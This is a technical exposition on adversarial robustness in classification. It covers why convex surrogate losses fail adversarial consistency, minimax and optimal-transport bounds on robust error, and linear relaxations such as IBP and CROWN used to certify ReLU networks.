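Robust error is a count, so it is piecewise constant in a classifier's weights and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Minimising it exactly is NP-hard for most families of classifier. Practitioners therefore minimise a surrogate loss $\varphi$ of the margin, usually a convex one, which keeps robust training convex for linear classifiers. Such a loss is a safe substitute for error when there is no attacker, but minimising it under attack can fail to minimise robust error.

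### Why convex losses are safe without an attacker

Take a binary problem with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and suppose that at some input the label is $+1$ with probability $p$. A score of $\alpha$ there has an expected loss of

$$C(p,\alpha) = p\,\varphi(\alpha) + (1-p)\,\varphi(-\alpha).$$

The slope of $C$ at $\alpha=0$ is $(2p-1)\varphi'(0)$. If $\varphi$ slopes downwards at zero and $p>\tfrac12$, this slope is negative, so for a convex loss, $C$ has its minimum at a positive score, which is the sign that makes the fewest errors. With $p=0.7$, the minimum is at a score of 1 for the hinge loss and about 0.85 for the logistic loss.

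A classifier that can take any value at any input can minimise the expected loss at every input at once. A surrogate loss is consistent if every sequence of classifiers that drives its average to the minimum also drives the classification error to its minimum. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that a convex loss is consistent exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The hinge and logistic losses both meet this condition.

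When $p=\tfrac12$, the expected value of a convex loss has a minimum at a score of zero. Without an attacker, this does not increase the error, since either label is wrong half the time. With an attacker, scores close to zero can increase the error, because their sign can change within a perturbation set. The attacker can then move positive examples to a point with a negative score and negative examples to a point with a positive score.

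### A counterexample for every convex loss

A surrogate is adversarially consistent if the same implication holds under attack. For every data distribution, any sequence of classifiers that minimises the average worst-case surrogate loss must also minimise robust error. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, proved that a continuous, non-increasing loss that tends to zero for large margins has this property if and only if

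$$\tfrac12\big(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)\big) < \varphi(0) \quad\text{for some } \alpha.$$

No convex loss satisfies the condition. Zero is the midpoint of $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$, so convexity gives $\tfrac12(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha))\ge\varphi(0)$ for every $\alpha$.

One distribution is enough to show that such losses fail. The idea comes from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022). Suppose both classes are equally common and the inputs of each are uniformly distributed on the same ball of radius $\varepsilon$. The input then carries no information about the label, so every classifier has an error of at least 50%. A classifier that gives every input the same label has an error of exactly 50%, and no attack can change its output, so the smallest robust error is 50%.

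A constant score of zero attains the smallest average surrogate loss, $\varphi(0)$. By convexity, any score $\alpha$ has average loss $\tfrac12(\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha))\ge\varphi(0)$ before an attack, and an attack can only increase it.

Now let $f_n$ give a score of $1/n$ everywhere except at the centre of the ball, where it gives $-1/n$. The centre has probability zero, so the ordinary error stays at 50%. But the centre lies within $\varepsilon$ of every input, so an attacker can move any positive example there and raise its loss to $\varphi(-1/n)$. A negative example anywhere else already has a positive score, and the attacker can move one at the centre to a neighbouring point, so its loss under attack is also $\varphi(-1/n)$. Robust error is therefore 100% for every $n$, yet the surrogate loss under attack, $\varphi(-1/n)$, tends to its minimum, $\varphi(0)$, as $n$ grows.

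| Classifier | Average worst-case logistic loss | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 everywhere | 0.694 | 50% |
| 0.1, but −0.1 at the centre | 0.744 | 100% |
| 0.01 everywhere | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.01, but −0.01 at the centre | 0.698 | 100% |

The constant classifier in each pair has the lower logistic loss, but only by $1/(2n)$. This difference vanishes as the scores shrink, while the difference in robust error stays at 50 percentage points. A training algorithm that stops at a surrogate loss of 0.70 could have found either kind of classifier.

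### Non-convex losses that pass, and their cost

The $\rho$-margin loss is 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of $\rho$, and stays there:

$$\varphi_\rho(\alpha)=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1-\alpha/\rho)\big).$$

At $\alpha=\rho$, the average of $\varphi_\rho(\alpha)$ and $\varphi_\rho(-\alpha)$ is $\tfrac12$, and $\varphi_\rho(0)=1$, so the condition holds. In the counterexample, every $f_n$ now has surrogate loss 1, whereas a constant score of $\rho$ has surrogate loss $\tfrac12$.

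The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{\alpha})$ is nonconvex but still not adversarially consistent, because its values at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ always average $\tfrac12$, which is also its value at zero. Meunier and colleagues proposed shifting it to $1/(1+e^{\alpha-\tau})$ with $\tau>0$. With $\tau=1$, the value at zero rises to 0.73, while the average still tends to $\tfrac12$ for large $\alpha$, so the average can fall below the value at zero. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that this loss and similar ones were adversarially consistent, and Frank and Niles-Weed proved it.

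These losses are harder to optimise. The $\rho$-margin loss is flat below a margin of zero, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient. The shifted sigmoid has a slope everywhere, but with $\tau=1$ and a margin of $-5$ the slope is about $-0.0025$, compared with $-0.99$ for the logistic loss. The examples that the classifier gets most wrong therefore have little influence on gradient updates. For linear classifiers, a non-convex loss also removes the guarantee that a local minimum is global. Neural networks lack this guarantee even with a convex loss, but weak gradients are still a problem for them.

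### How the result depends on the family of classifiers

Frank and Niles-Weed let the classifier be any measurable function, which in practice means any function. Real training searches a smaller family, and earlier work on such families mostly studied calibration, a weaker property than consistency. A surrogate is calibrated if, at a single input with fixed label probabilities, nearly minimising the surrogate loss also nearly minimises the robust error. Calibration and consistency are equivalent when there is no attacker and the functions are unrestricted. Under attack, calibration is still necessary for consistency but not always sufficient, because the best score at one input can depend on nearby inputs.

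In *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020) studied linear classifiers with a weight vector of length 1 under $\ell_2$ attacks. Such a classifier is robustly correct exactly when its ordinary margin exceeds $\varepsilon$, so they applied the surrogate to the ordinary margin. For inputs with $p$ near $\tfrac12$, a calibrated loss must give a higher expected loss to scores between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ than to scores outside that band. With a convex loss, the sum $\varphi(\alpha)+\varphi(-\alpha)$ is smallest at zero, the middle of the band, so no convex loss is calibrated. The shifted sigmoid, which is nonconvex, is calibrated. In a toy example, they compared a shifted hinge loss with a shifted ramp loss, a clipped linear loss of the same type as the $\rho$-margin loss. After training, 10.4% of points lay within 0.1 of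 the decision boundary with the hinge loss and 1.2% with the ramp loss, though the hinge classifier had the lower ordinary error.

Bao and colleagues originally claimed that their calibrated losses were also consistent, but withdrew the claim in a corrigendum after Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) showed it was false in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They proved that no continuous loss of the margin is consistent for linear classifiers on every distribution, even if the trainer uses its worst-case value. Their proof labels points on a disk with a linear rule, then flips labels with a probability that varies asymmetrically across the disk. The original rule remains the most robust linear classifier, but minimising the surrogate gives a different one. Although the $\rho$-margin loss is adversarially consistent over all functions, it is therefore not consistent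 over linear ones. Awasthi and colleagues also showed that, under general conditions, it is consistent when the family contains a minimiser of the surrogate.

The same work extended the negative calibration result from linear classifiers to ReLU networks with one hidden layer, and also covered the worst-case convex losses that adversarial training uses. In *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial Robustness*, Awasthi, Mao and colleagues (2021) then ruled out convex losses for most of the common families of classifiers under a less demanding definition of calibration, which makes the failure more serious.

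Meunier and colleagues objected that some of this earlier work counted a score of exactly zero as an error for both labels. Under that convention, convex losses fail even without an attacker, because at a single input with $p=\tfrac12$ a score of zero would minimise the surrogate and always be wrong. They assigned zero a fixed sign and still found that no convex loss is calibrated over all measurable functions. The counterexample above does not depend on the convention, since its scores are never zero.

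They also found that if some classifier has zero robust error, every loss that is consistent without an attacker, including convex ones, is also consistent with an attacker. The two classes are then far enough apart that the best label at each possible input is certain.

### A minimax theorem over distributions

The distributions between these extremes need a description of the best attack. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the negative and positive inputs. An attacker who moves every input by at most $\varepsilon$ turns them into new distributions $P_0'$ and $P_1'$. The largest distance that any input must move, under the best plan for turning one distribution into another, is their Wasserstein-∞ distance, so the attacker can reach every distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the original in this metric. The minimax theorem states that

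$$\min_f \,(\text{robust error of } f) \;=\; \max_{P_0',\,P_1'}\; \min_f \,(\text{ordinary error of } f \text{ on } P_0',P_1').$$

On the left side, the attacker chooses how to shift the data after seeing the classifier. On the right side, the attacker commits to two shifted distributions first, and the learner then chooses the classifier. The right side cannot be larger, because a classifier's robust error is at least its ordinary error on any shifted data. This inequality is weak duality, and the theorem strengthens it to an equality. Pydi and Jog (2021) proved a version for distributions with densities, and Frank and Niles-Weed removed that assumption.

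Suppose both classes are equally common and normally distributed on a line, with standard deviation 1 and means $-1$ and $1$. Without an attack, the best classifier predicts the sign of $x$ and has an error of 15.9%. An attacker with $\varepsilon=0.5$ can move each class half a unit towards the other. The best classifier for the shifted data has an error of 30.9%, so no classifier has a lower robust error. Predicting the sign of $x$ has this robust error, since it fails under attack only on positive examples below 0.5 and negative examples above $-0.5$. It therefore minimises robust error, and no attack with the same $\varepsilon$ can raise the lowest achievable error above 30.9%.

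An analogous theorem holds for the surrogate, with the smallest surrogate loss on the shifted data in place of the smallest error. Frank and Niles-Weed used the pair of theorems to show that their condition is sufficient. Take an optimal attack for the surrogate and a sequence of classifiers that minimises the worst-case surrogate loss. Two things must happen in the limit:

- The classifiers minimise the ordinary surrogate loss on the shifted data. If the condition holds, this forces their scores on those data away from zero.
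- The shifted inputs become worst-case inputs for the classifiers. If a classifier were right at the shifted input but wrong elsewhere in the same perturbation set, the loss there would be at least $\varphi(0)$, and clearly lower at the shifted input, which would then not be the worst.

An attack therefore succeeds only if it succeeds at the shifted input, except on a vanishing share of examples, so robust error tends to the ordinary error on the shifted data, which is the smallest possible. The first step can fail for a convex loss, because its scores on the shifted data may approach zero.

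The theorems give a stronger result more easily for the $\rho$-margin loss. Its smallest expected value at an input is $\min(p,1-p)$, the same as the smallest error, so the two minimax problems have the same value. The loss is also never below the error. Subtracting the common minimum therefore shows that a classifier's excess robust error (its robust error minus the minimum) is at most its excess surrogate loss.

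### When a convex loss is still consistent

The counterexample rules out a guarantee for all distributions, but a convex loss may still be adversarially consistent for a particular one. In *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) proved that when the data have a density, this happens exactly when the optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. Here a classifier is represented by the set of inputs it labels positive, and it is optimal if no classifier has a lower robust error. Two optimal classifiers $A_1$ and $A_2$ are equivalent up to degeneracy if every set that contains $A_1\cap A_2$ and lies inside $A_1\cup A_2$ is also optimal. The optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if all optimal classifiers are equivalent in this sense.

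In the counterexample, labelling everything positive and labelling everything negative are both optimal. The classifier that labels every point except the centre positive lies between them but has a robust error of 100%, so the optimal classifier is not unique up to degeneracy. Frank also shows that this uniqueness holds if and only if some optimal attack leaves the two classes equally likely only on a set of probability zero.

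The normal distributions with means $-1$ and $1$ meet this condition for every $\varepsilon<1$, because the shifted densities cross at a single point. At $\varepsilon=1$ the attacker can make the two classes identical, so both constant classifiers are optimal and convex losses are no longer consistent. If the two normal distributions instead share a mean and have different variances, the optimal classifier is unique for every $\varepsilon$.

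Frank calls the original counterexample atypical, which is fair because its classes coincide exactly. It is less clear how often uniqueness fails in general. Frank cites a one-dimensional distribution for which it fails at every positive radius, even though the best classifier without an attacker is unique. The known methods for finding all optimal classifiers up to equivalence work only in one dimension, and no known general condition guarantees uniqueness. The theorem also applies to unrestricted functions, so the negative results for linear classifiers still hold.

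### How quickly robust error falls

Consistency describes only what happens as the excess surrogate loss approaches zero, but a training run stops while that excess is still positive. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounded the excess robust error that can remain at that point.

The bound is simplest when zero robust error is achievable. If an attack succeeds on an example, the worst-case margin is zero or negative and the worst-case loss is at least $\varphi(0)$. Averaging over the data gives

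$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average worst-case surrogate loss}}{\varphi(0)}.$$

With the logistic loss, $\varphi(0)=\ln 2$, so an average worst-case loss of 0.1 means the robust error is at most 14.4%. This bound holds for any data, but if the classes overlap, the surrogate loss cannot reach zero and the bound never becomes tight.

For overlapping classes, Frank assumed a version of the Massart condition from the previous section. Let $p^*$ be the probability of a positive label at an input after an optimal attack on the surrogate, and suppose it always differs from $\tfrac12$ by at least $c$. Then

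$$\text{excess robust error} \;\le\; \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess surrogate loss}}{\varphi(0)-C^*(\tfrac12-c)},$$

where $C^*(p)$ is the smallest value of $C(p,\alpha)$. For the hinge loss the denominator is $2c$. Frank's example has two separated intervals in which the label is right three times out of four, and a radius too small to bridge the gap. There $c=\tfrac14$ and the overall factor is about 5.2, so bringing the excess robust error below 1% requires an excess hinge loss below about 0.002. As $c$ shrinks to zero the factor grows without limit. An adversarially consistent loss keeps a finite factor even at $c=0$, since $C^*(\tfrac12)$ is below $\varphi(0)$.

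The condition is hard to check because it applies to the attacked data. Frank notes that the original data can satisfy it even when the optimal classifier is not unique, and it is an open question which properties of the original data would guarantee the condition.

A third bound needs only uniqueness up to degeneracy, but convergence can be slower, depending on how much of the attacked data has $p^*$ close to $\tfrac12$. For the two normal distributions, the limit on this share is inversely proportional to the remaining distance between the shifted means, and the bound becomes useless as that distance goes to zero. The choice of convex loss also matters. Even without an attacker, smooth and strictly convex losses such as the logistic loss guarantee at best a square-root rate, so an excess loss of 0.005 can leave an excess error of about 0.1. Frank does not know whether the adversarial bounds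 are the best possible.

### Bounds on the robust accuracy of any classifier

The minimax theorem also lets us tell whether robust error is high because training found a poor classifier or because the attacker is strong enough to defeat every classifier. For a finite dataset, solving the attacker's optimisation problem numerically gives the smallest robust error that any classifier could have.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, found the smallest number of robust errors any classifier can make on a set of examples from two classes. Two examples with different labels conflict if their perturbation sets share a point, because any label a classifier gives that point is wrong for one of them. Let $m$ be the largest number of conflicting pairs that can be formed using each example at most once. Every classifier fails on at least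 one example in each pair, so it makes at least $m$ errors. By König's theorem on bipartite graphs, some set of $m$ examples includes at least one from every conflict. Removing that set leaves no conflicts, so some classifier is robustly correct on all the remaining examples. The minimum is therefore exactly $m$.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.5$, with positive examples at 0, 2 and 5 on a line and negative examples at 1, 3 and 9. Two examples with opposite labels conflict if they are at most $2\varepsilon=1$ apart, so the conflicts are 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3. The pairs 0–1 and 2–3 have no example in common, and every classifier fails on at least one example in each, so it fails on at least two of the six. Failing only on the examples at 1 and 2 is enough to resolve all three conflicts, so the best robust accuracy is 4/6.

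Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, where the goal is to move one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here a move between conflicting examples has cost 0 and any other move has cost 1. If $T$ is the lowest total cost for two equally common classes, the smallest robust error is $(1-T)/2$. In the earlier case, one third of the examples stay unpaired, so $T=\tfrac13$ and the error is $\tfrac13$. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) also computes optimal attacks by matching and derives explicit bounds from the geometry of the two classes.

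With more than two classes, pairs are not enough. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, replaced the matching with a linear program. Their classifier may be randomised, and $q_v$ is the probability that it labels example $v$ correctly under the worst attack. If $s_v$ is the share of the data that $v$ represents, the best robust accuracy is the solution of

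$$\text{maximise } \sum_v s_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0, \quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \;\text{ for every conflict set } e.$$

A conflict set contains examples of different classes whose perturbation sets all share a point. The constraint holds because the probabilities the classifier assigns to the classes at that point sum to 1.

Consider three equally common examples, one from each of three classes. If all three perturbation sets share a point, the best robust accuracy is $\tfrac13$. If each pair overlaps but no point lies in all three, the classifier can divide its probability equally between the two possible classes in each overlap. Every $q_v$ is then $\tfrac12$, and so is the accuracy. The dual program proves that this is optimal by giving each of the three pairs a weight of $\tfrac16$. Each example belongs to two pairs, whose weights add up to its share of $\tfrac13$,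 and the total weight is $\tfrac12$. The weights also describe an attack in which each example moves at random to one of its two overlaps, where the classifier must guess between two equally likely classes. A classifier without randomness can classify only one of the three examples robustly, so the program gives a bound that ordinary networks may be unable to reach.

The number of possible conflict sets grows quickly with the number of classes, so Dai and colleagues also solved the program with only the small ones. Dropping constraints can only raise the maximum, so the result is still a valid upper limit on robust accuracy. They obtained a lower limit on the same maximum by generalising a bound from graph theory, and the two limits nearly coincided at the radii common in practice. Combining the results for all pairs of classes took less computation but gave a very loose limit. *Lower Bounds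 on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends such bounds from the count of errors to general loss functions, which allows a comparison with the losses that networks minimise in training.

### Is the lost accuracy inherent in the task?

In some tasks, robustness unavoidably reduces ordinary accuracy. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two normal distributions with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance. If the covariance is the identity, the attacker chooses the permitted shift $z$ that minimises the length of $\mu-z$. This is a convex problem, and a linear classifier with weights $\mu-z$ is optimal.

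Suppose $\mu$ has one strong feature with value 1 and 100 weak features with value 0.1 each, and the attacker can change every feature by 0.1. The attacker's best shift reduces every weak feature to 0 and the strong one to 0.9, so the optimal robust classifier uses only the strong feature.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker (all features) | 7.9% | 26.2% |
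| Best under attack (strong feature only) | 15.9% | 18.4% |

No training method can avoid this trade-off, because the first classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error and the second has the lowest possible robust error.

On image datasets, by contrast, the error of robustly trained networks exceeds the transport bound. Bhagoji and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and found that the gap grew with the radius and was especially large on CIFAR-10. Dai and colleagues found a much larger gap with several classes than with two. Conflicts between the images in these datasets therefore explain only part of the networks' robust error. The bounds can also be used to check how much of the accuracy lost in certified training such conflicts explain, which a later section covers.

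However, a low bound is weak evidence that a robust classifier can be found. The bound allows every possible function, including one that memorises the dataset, and depends only on the examples in the sample. Suppose 1,000 images of random pixels were labelled by coin toss. No classifier could do better than 50% on new images generated and labelled the same way. But random images lie so far apart that at a small radius no two in the sample would conflict, and the bound would permit a robust accuracy of 100%. A high bound on a large sample would be good evidence that the task itself causes the robust error, whereas a low one leaves open whether the cause is the training method, the network or the limited data.

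## Linear relaxations of a ReLU network

A linear classifier has an exact certificate because its score is linear in the attacker's change to the input. The score of a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so a fast verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin rather than its exact value. The most common bounds replace each ReLU with linear inequalities, and they differ in which inequalities they keep and how much computation they need.

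### The source of the non-convexity

Let $x^{(0)}$ be the perturbed input, and number the hidden layers from 1 to $L$. Layer $k$ has pre-activations $v^{(k)}$ and outputs $x^{(k)}$. The margin against one rival class is linear in the last hidden layer, so it has the form $c\cdot x^{(L)}+c_0$, where $c$ is the difference between two rows of the final weight matrix. Verification is then the problem

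$$\text{minimise } c\cdot x^{(L)}+c_0 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x^{(0)}\in S(x),\quad v^{(k)}=W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\quad x^{(k)}=\max(0,v^{(k)}).$$

The objective is linear, the perturbation set is convex and the equations for $v^{(k)}$ are affine, so only the ReLU equations of unstable neurons make the problem non-convex. For a neuron with input $v$ and output $y$, the pairs $(-1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ both satisfy $y=\max(0,v)$, but their midpoint $(0,\tfrac12)$ does not.

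### The triangle relaxation

Suppose the verifier already knows that an unstable neuron's input lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. Over this range, the graph of the ReLU consists of a segment from $(l,0)$ to $(0,0)$ and another from $(0,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both segments is the triangle with those three corners. Its sides give the inequalities

$$y\ge 0,\qquad y\ge v,\qquad y\le \frac{u(v-l)}{u-l}.$$

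The last inequality bounds the output above by the chord from $(l,0)$ to $(u,u)$. The triangle is tallest at $v=0$, where the true output is 0 and the relaxation allows anything up to $u|l|/(u-l)$. With $u=1$, this height is 0.5 for $l=-1$ and 0.09 for $l=-0.1$, so a neuron that is nearly stable adds little error.

Ehlers used the triangle relaxation in 2017 as one step of an exact solver. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, used it by itself as a verifier. If triangles replace the ReLU equations and the perturbation set is a box, every constraint is linear, so the problem is a linear program. If the perturbation set is an $\ell_2$ ball, the problem is still convex but not linear.

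Since this is a relaxation, its optimum is at most the true smallest margin, so a positive optimum for every rival class certifies the input. If the optimum is zero or negative for some rival, the solution contains a permitted input $x^{(0)}$, which the verifier can run through the real network. If the network misclassifies $x^{(0)}$, then $x^{(0)}$ is an adversarial example; otherwise, the case remains undecided.

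Wong and Kolter point out that the same test works on inputs whose label is unknown if the verifier uses the predicted class in place of the true one. If the test succeeds, the network predicts the same class everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the input, so the input cannot be a perturbed version of an example that the network would have classified differently. Flagging the inputs that fail the test therefore catches every successful attack within the radius, along with some harmless inputs.

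### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to bound the margin is to keep only a lower and an upper value for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each layer's intervals as a vector of centres $\mu$ and a vector of radii $r$. An affine layer turns them into

$$\mu' = W\mu+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

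where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The pre-activations then lie between $\mu'-r'$ and $\mu'+r'$. The ReLU is an increasing function, so applying it to both ends gives the interval for the neuron's output. The whole computation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

Gowal and colleagues merge the final layer with the subtraction of class scores, which can give a tighter bound on the margin than bounding each score separately. Suppose a hidden neuron $h$ lies between 1 and 3, the true class has score $2h$ and the rival has score $h$. Separate intervals for the scores are $[2,6]$ and $[1,3]$, which give a lower bound of $2-3=-1$ on the margin. With the merged layer, the margin is $2h-h=h$, and the lower bound is 1.

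IBP makes the same kind of error at every other layer, where no such merging is possible, because an interval does not record how one neuron varies with another. This affects stable neurons too. An active neuron satisfies $y=v$ exactly, but IBP keeps only the range of $y$. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) notes that the other common relaxations handle affine layers exactly and lose precision only at the ReLUs.

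### Backward linear bounds

A tighter method bounds the margin by a linear function of the input. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced it as CROWN. DeepPoly, which appeared soon afterwards, is mathematically identical to CROWN, according to *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023). DeepPoly also accounts for floating-point rounding, which could otherwise invalidate a certificate with a very small positive bound.

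CROWN places each unstable ReLU between two lines:

$$\alpha v \;\le\; \max(0,v) \;\le\; \frac{u(v-l)}{u-l},\qquad 0\le\alpha\le1.$$

The upper line is the chord of the triangle. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 keeps it below the ReLU.

The computation starts at the margin and works back to the input. Let $a^{(k)}$ be the coefficients of the current bound on the outputs of layer $k$, starting with $a^{(L)}=c$. A neuron with a positive coefficient makes the margin smallest when its output is as low as possible, so the method substitutes the lower line. For a negative coefficient it substitutes the upper line. Each coefficient is therefore multiplied by a slope:

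$$g_j^{(k)}=d_j\,a_j^{(k)},\qquad d_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if neuron } j \text{ is always active},\\ 0 & \text{if it is always inactive},\\ \alpha_j & \text{if it is unstable and } a_j^{(k)}\ge0,\\ u_j/(u_j-l_j) & \text{if it is unstable and } a_j^{(k)}<0.\end{cases}$$

The result is linear in the pre-activations $v^{(k)}$. Replacing them by $W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)}$ gives new coefficients $a^{(k-1)}=(W^{(k)})^\top g^{(k)}$ on the layer before, and the process repeats. At the input, the remaining function is linear, and the dual-norm identity for linear classifiers gives its minimum over the perturbation set. The final bound is

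$$a^{(0)}\cdot x-\varepsilon\|a^{(0)}\|_* \;+\; c_0+\sum_k b^{(k)}\cdot g^{(k)} \;-\!\!\sum_{\substack{\text{unstable } j\\ a_j<0}}\!|a_j|\,\frac{u_j|l_j|}{u_j-l_j}.$$

Each term of the last sum is the height of a neuron's triangle times the size of that neuron's coefficient. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the same test at the core of the α,β-CROWN verifier. The verifier constructs an affine lower bound and checks whether its minimum is positive.

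Salman and colleagues observe that this procedure gives the IBP bound if the substitution stops at the previous layer and treats that layer's intervals as the perturbation set.

The method works for any activation function that lies between two known lines, not only ReLUs. When the inputs of a tanh neuron are all positive, the curve is concave, so a tangent lies above it and a chord lies below it. When the input range includes zero, Zhang and colleagues draw the upper line through the left end of the curve and tangent to the curve at a positive point, which they find by binary search.

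### Choosing the lower slope

Any $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, but some give much better bounds than others. Take the two neurons from the first section, $h_1=\max(0,x+2)$ and $h_2=\max(0,x)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and 1, and let the margin be $h_2-\tfrac12h_1+1.25$. The stable neuron $h_1$ equals $x+2$. The unstable neuron $h_2$ has a positive coefficient, so the method replaces it with $\alpha x$. The lower bound is

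$$\alpha x-\tfrac12(x+2)+1.25=(\alpha-\tfrac12)x+0.25,$$

and its minimum over $x$ is $0.25-|\alpha-\tfrac12|$. The true smallest margin is 0.25. A slope of $\tfrac12$ gives exactly this value, while slopes of 0 and 1 both give $-0.25$ and fail to certify the input.

Fast-Lin, the earlier method of Weng and colleagues, gives the lower line the same slope as the chord, $u/(u-l)$. CROWN instead chooses the slope $\alpha\in[0,1]$ that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is $\tfrac12\alpha l^2$ to the left of zero and $\tfrac12(1-\alpha)u^2$ to the right. The sum is linear in $\alpha$, so it is minimised at $\alpha=1$ if $u\ge|l|$ and at $\alpha=0$ otherwise.

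In the small example, Fast-Lin's slope of $\tfrac12$ happens to be the best one and CROWN's slope of 1 fails, but CROWN did better on the larger networks that Zhang and colleagues tested. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, CROWN certified an average radius 26% larger than Fast-Lin's and took 1.7 to 1.9 times as long. Both methods choose the slope one neuron at a time, but the best slope depends on the rest of the network. In the example, it depends on the term $-\tfrac12h_1$.

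α-CROWN therefore treats the slopes as variables and adjusts them by gradient steps that raise the final bound, moving any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. In the example, five steps of 0.1 from $\alpha=1$ reach the exact bound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no steps and states that each step adds one full backward pass.

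### The full linear program

The triangle program keeps both lower sides of every triangle, $y\ge0$ and $y\ge v$, so it does not require choosing the slope of a single lower line, as the backward method does. In the last example, it minimises $h_2-\tfrac12x+0.25$ subject to both inequalities. The optimum is 0.25, at $x=0$ and $h_2=0$.

Solving the relaxation as a linear program requires a general-purpose solver and a variable for each neuron. A ten-class problem needs nine linear programs per input, one for each rival class. The tightest version also solves two programs for every hidden neuron, to find its bounds $l$ and $u$. Salman and colleagues ran this version on a cluster of 1,000 machines, and their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took more than 22 years of processor time. The programs within a layer are independent and can run in parallel, but the layers must be processed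 in order. A compromise that takes less computation is to get the neuron bounds from a backward method and solve linear programs only for the margins.

### A worked example: the maximum of two inputs

Let two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ each range over $[0,1]$. One ReLU is enough to compute their maximum:

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=x_2+\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

The ReLU applied to $x_2$ is stable because $x_2$ is never negative, so a network can pass $x_2$ along unchanged. Let $v=x_1-x_2$ and $y=\max(0,v)$. The true range of the output is $[0,1]$.

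IBP computes the exact ranges $[-1,1]$ for $v$ and $[0,1]$ for $y$. It then adds the intervals for $x_2$ and $y$ to obtain $[0,2]$. The upper bound of 2 requires $x_2=1$ and $y=1$ at the same time, but $y=1$ is possible only when $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. The bound is too large by 1 because adding the intervals discards the dependence of $y$ on $x_2$.

The triangle for this neuron has $l=-1$ and $u=1$, so its chord is $y\le\tfrac12(v+1)$. Substituting $v=x_1-x_2$ gives

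$$x_2+y\;\le\;x_2+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2+1)\;=\;\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+1)\;\le\;1.5.$$

The two terms in $x_2$ now partly cancel, which is impossible with IBP. The lower sides give $x_2+y\ge x_2$ and $x_2+y\ge x_1$, so the lower bound of 0 is exact. CROWN also gives an upper bound of 1.5. This bound uses only the chord, so no choice of lower slope can improve it.

| Method | Upper bound | Relaxed values that reach it | True value of $y$ at those inputs |
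|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2 | $x_2=1,\ y=1$ | 0 |
| CROWN or triangle program | 1.5 | $x_1=x_2=1,\ y=0.5$ | 0 |
| Exact | 1 | $x_1=1,\ x_2=0,\ y=1$ | 1 |

The remaining excess of 0.5 arises because the triangle relates $y$ only to the difference $v$, not to $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately. The inputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,1)$ both have $v=0$, so the triangle allows $y=0.5$ at both. Any convex relaxation has to allow this value at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is midway between $(1,0)$, where $y=1$, and $(0,1)$, where $y=0$, but a tighter relaxation can exclude it at $(1,1)$, because a corner of the square is not an average of other permitted inputs. The true value of $y$ satisfies $y\le1-x_2$ for every permitted input, and adding this inequality would reduce the bound to 1. A relaxation in terms of only $v$ and $y$ cannot include it, because it involves $x_2$ separately.

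The differences affect which inputs a verifier can certify. If a classifier's margin is $1.8-\max(x_1,x_2)$, its true minimum is 0.8. IBP gives a lower bound of $-0.2$ and fails to certify the input, while the triangle relaxation gives 0.3 and succeeds. With 1.2 in place of 1.8, the true minimum is 0.2, which is still positive, but both methods fail.

### Bounds on earlier neurons, and how errors grow with depth

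Every triangle depends on a range $[l,u]$ for its neuron, which the verifier has to compute first. In the first hidden layer these ranges are exact, because each pre-activation is an affine function of the input and the dual-norm identity gives its smallest and largest values. For a neuron in a later layer, the verifier treats the part of the network up to that neuron as a separate network whose output is the neuron's pre-activation. It then bounds this output from below and above, using the ranges already found for the earlier layers.

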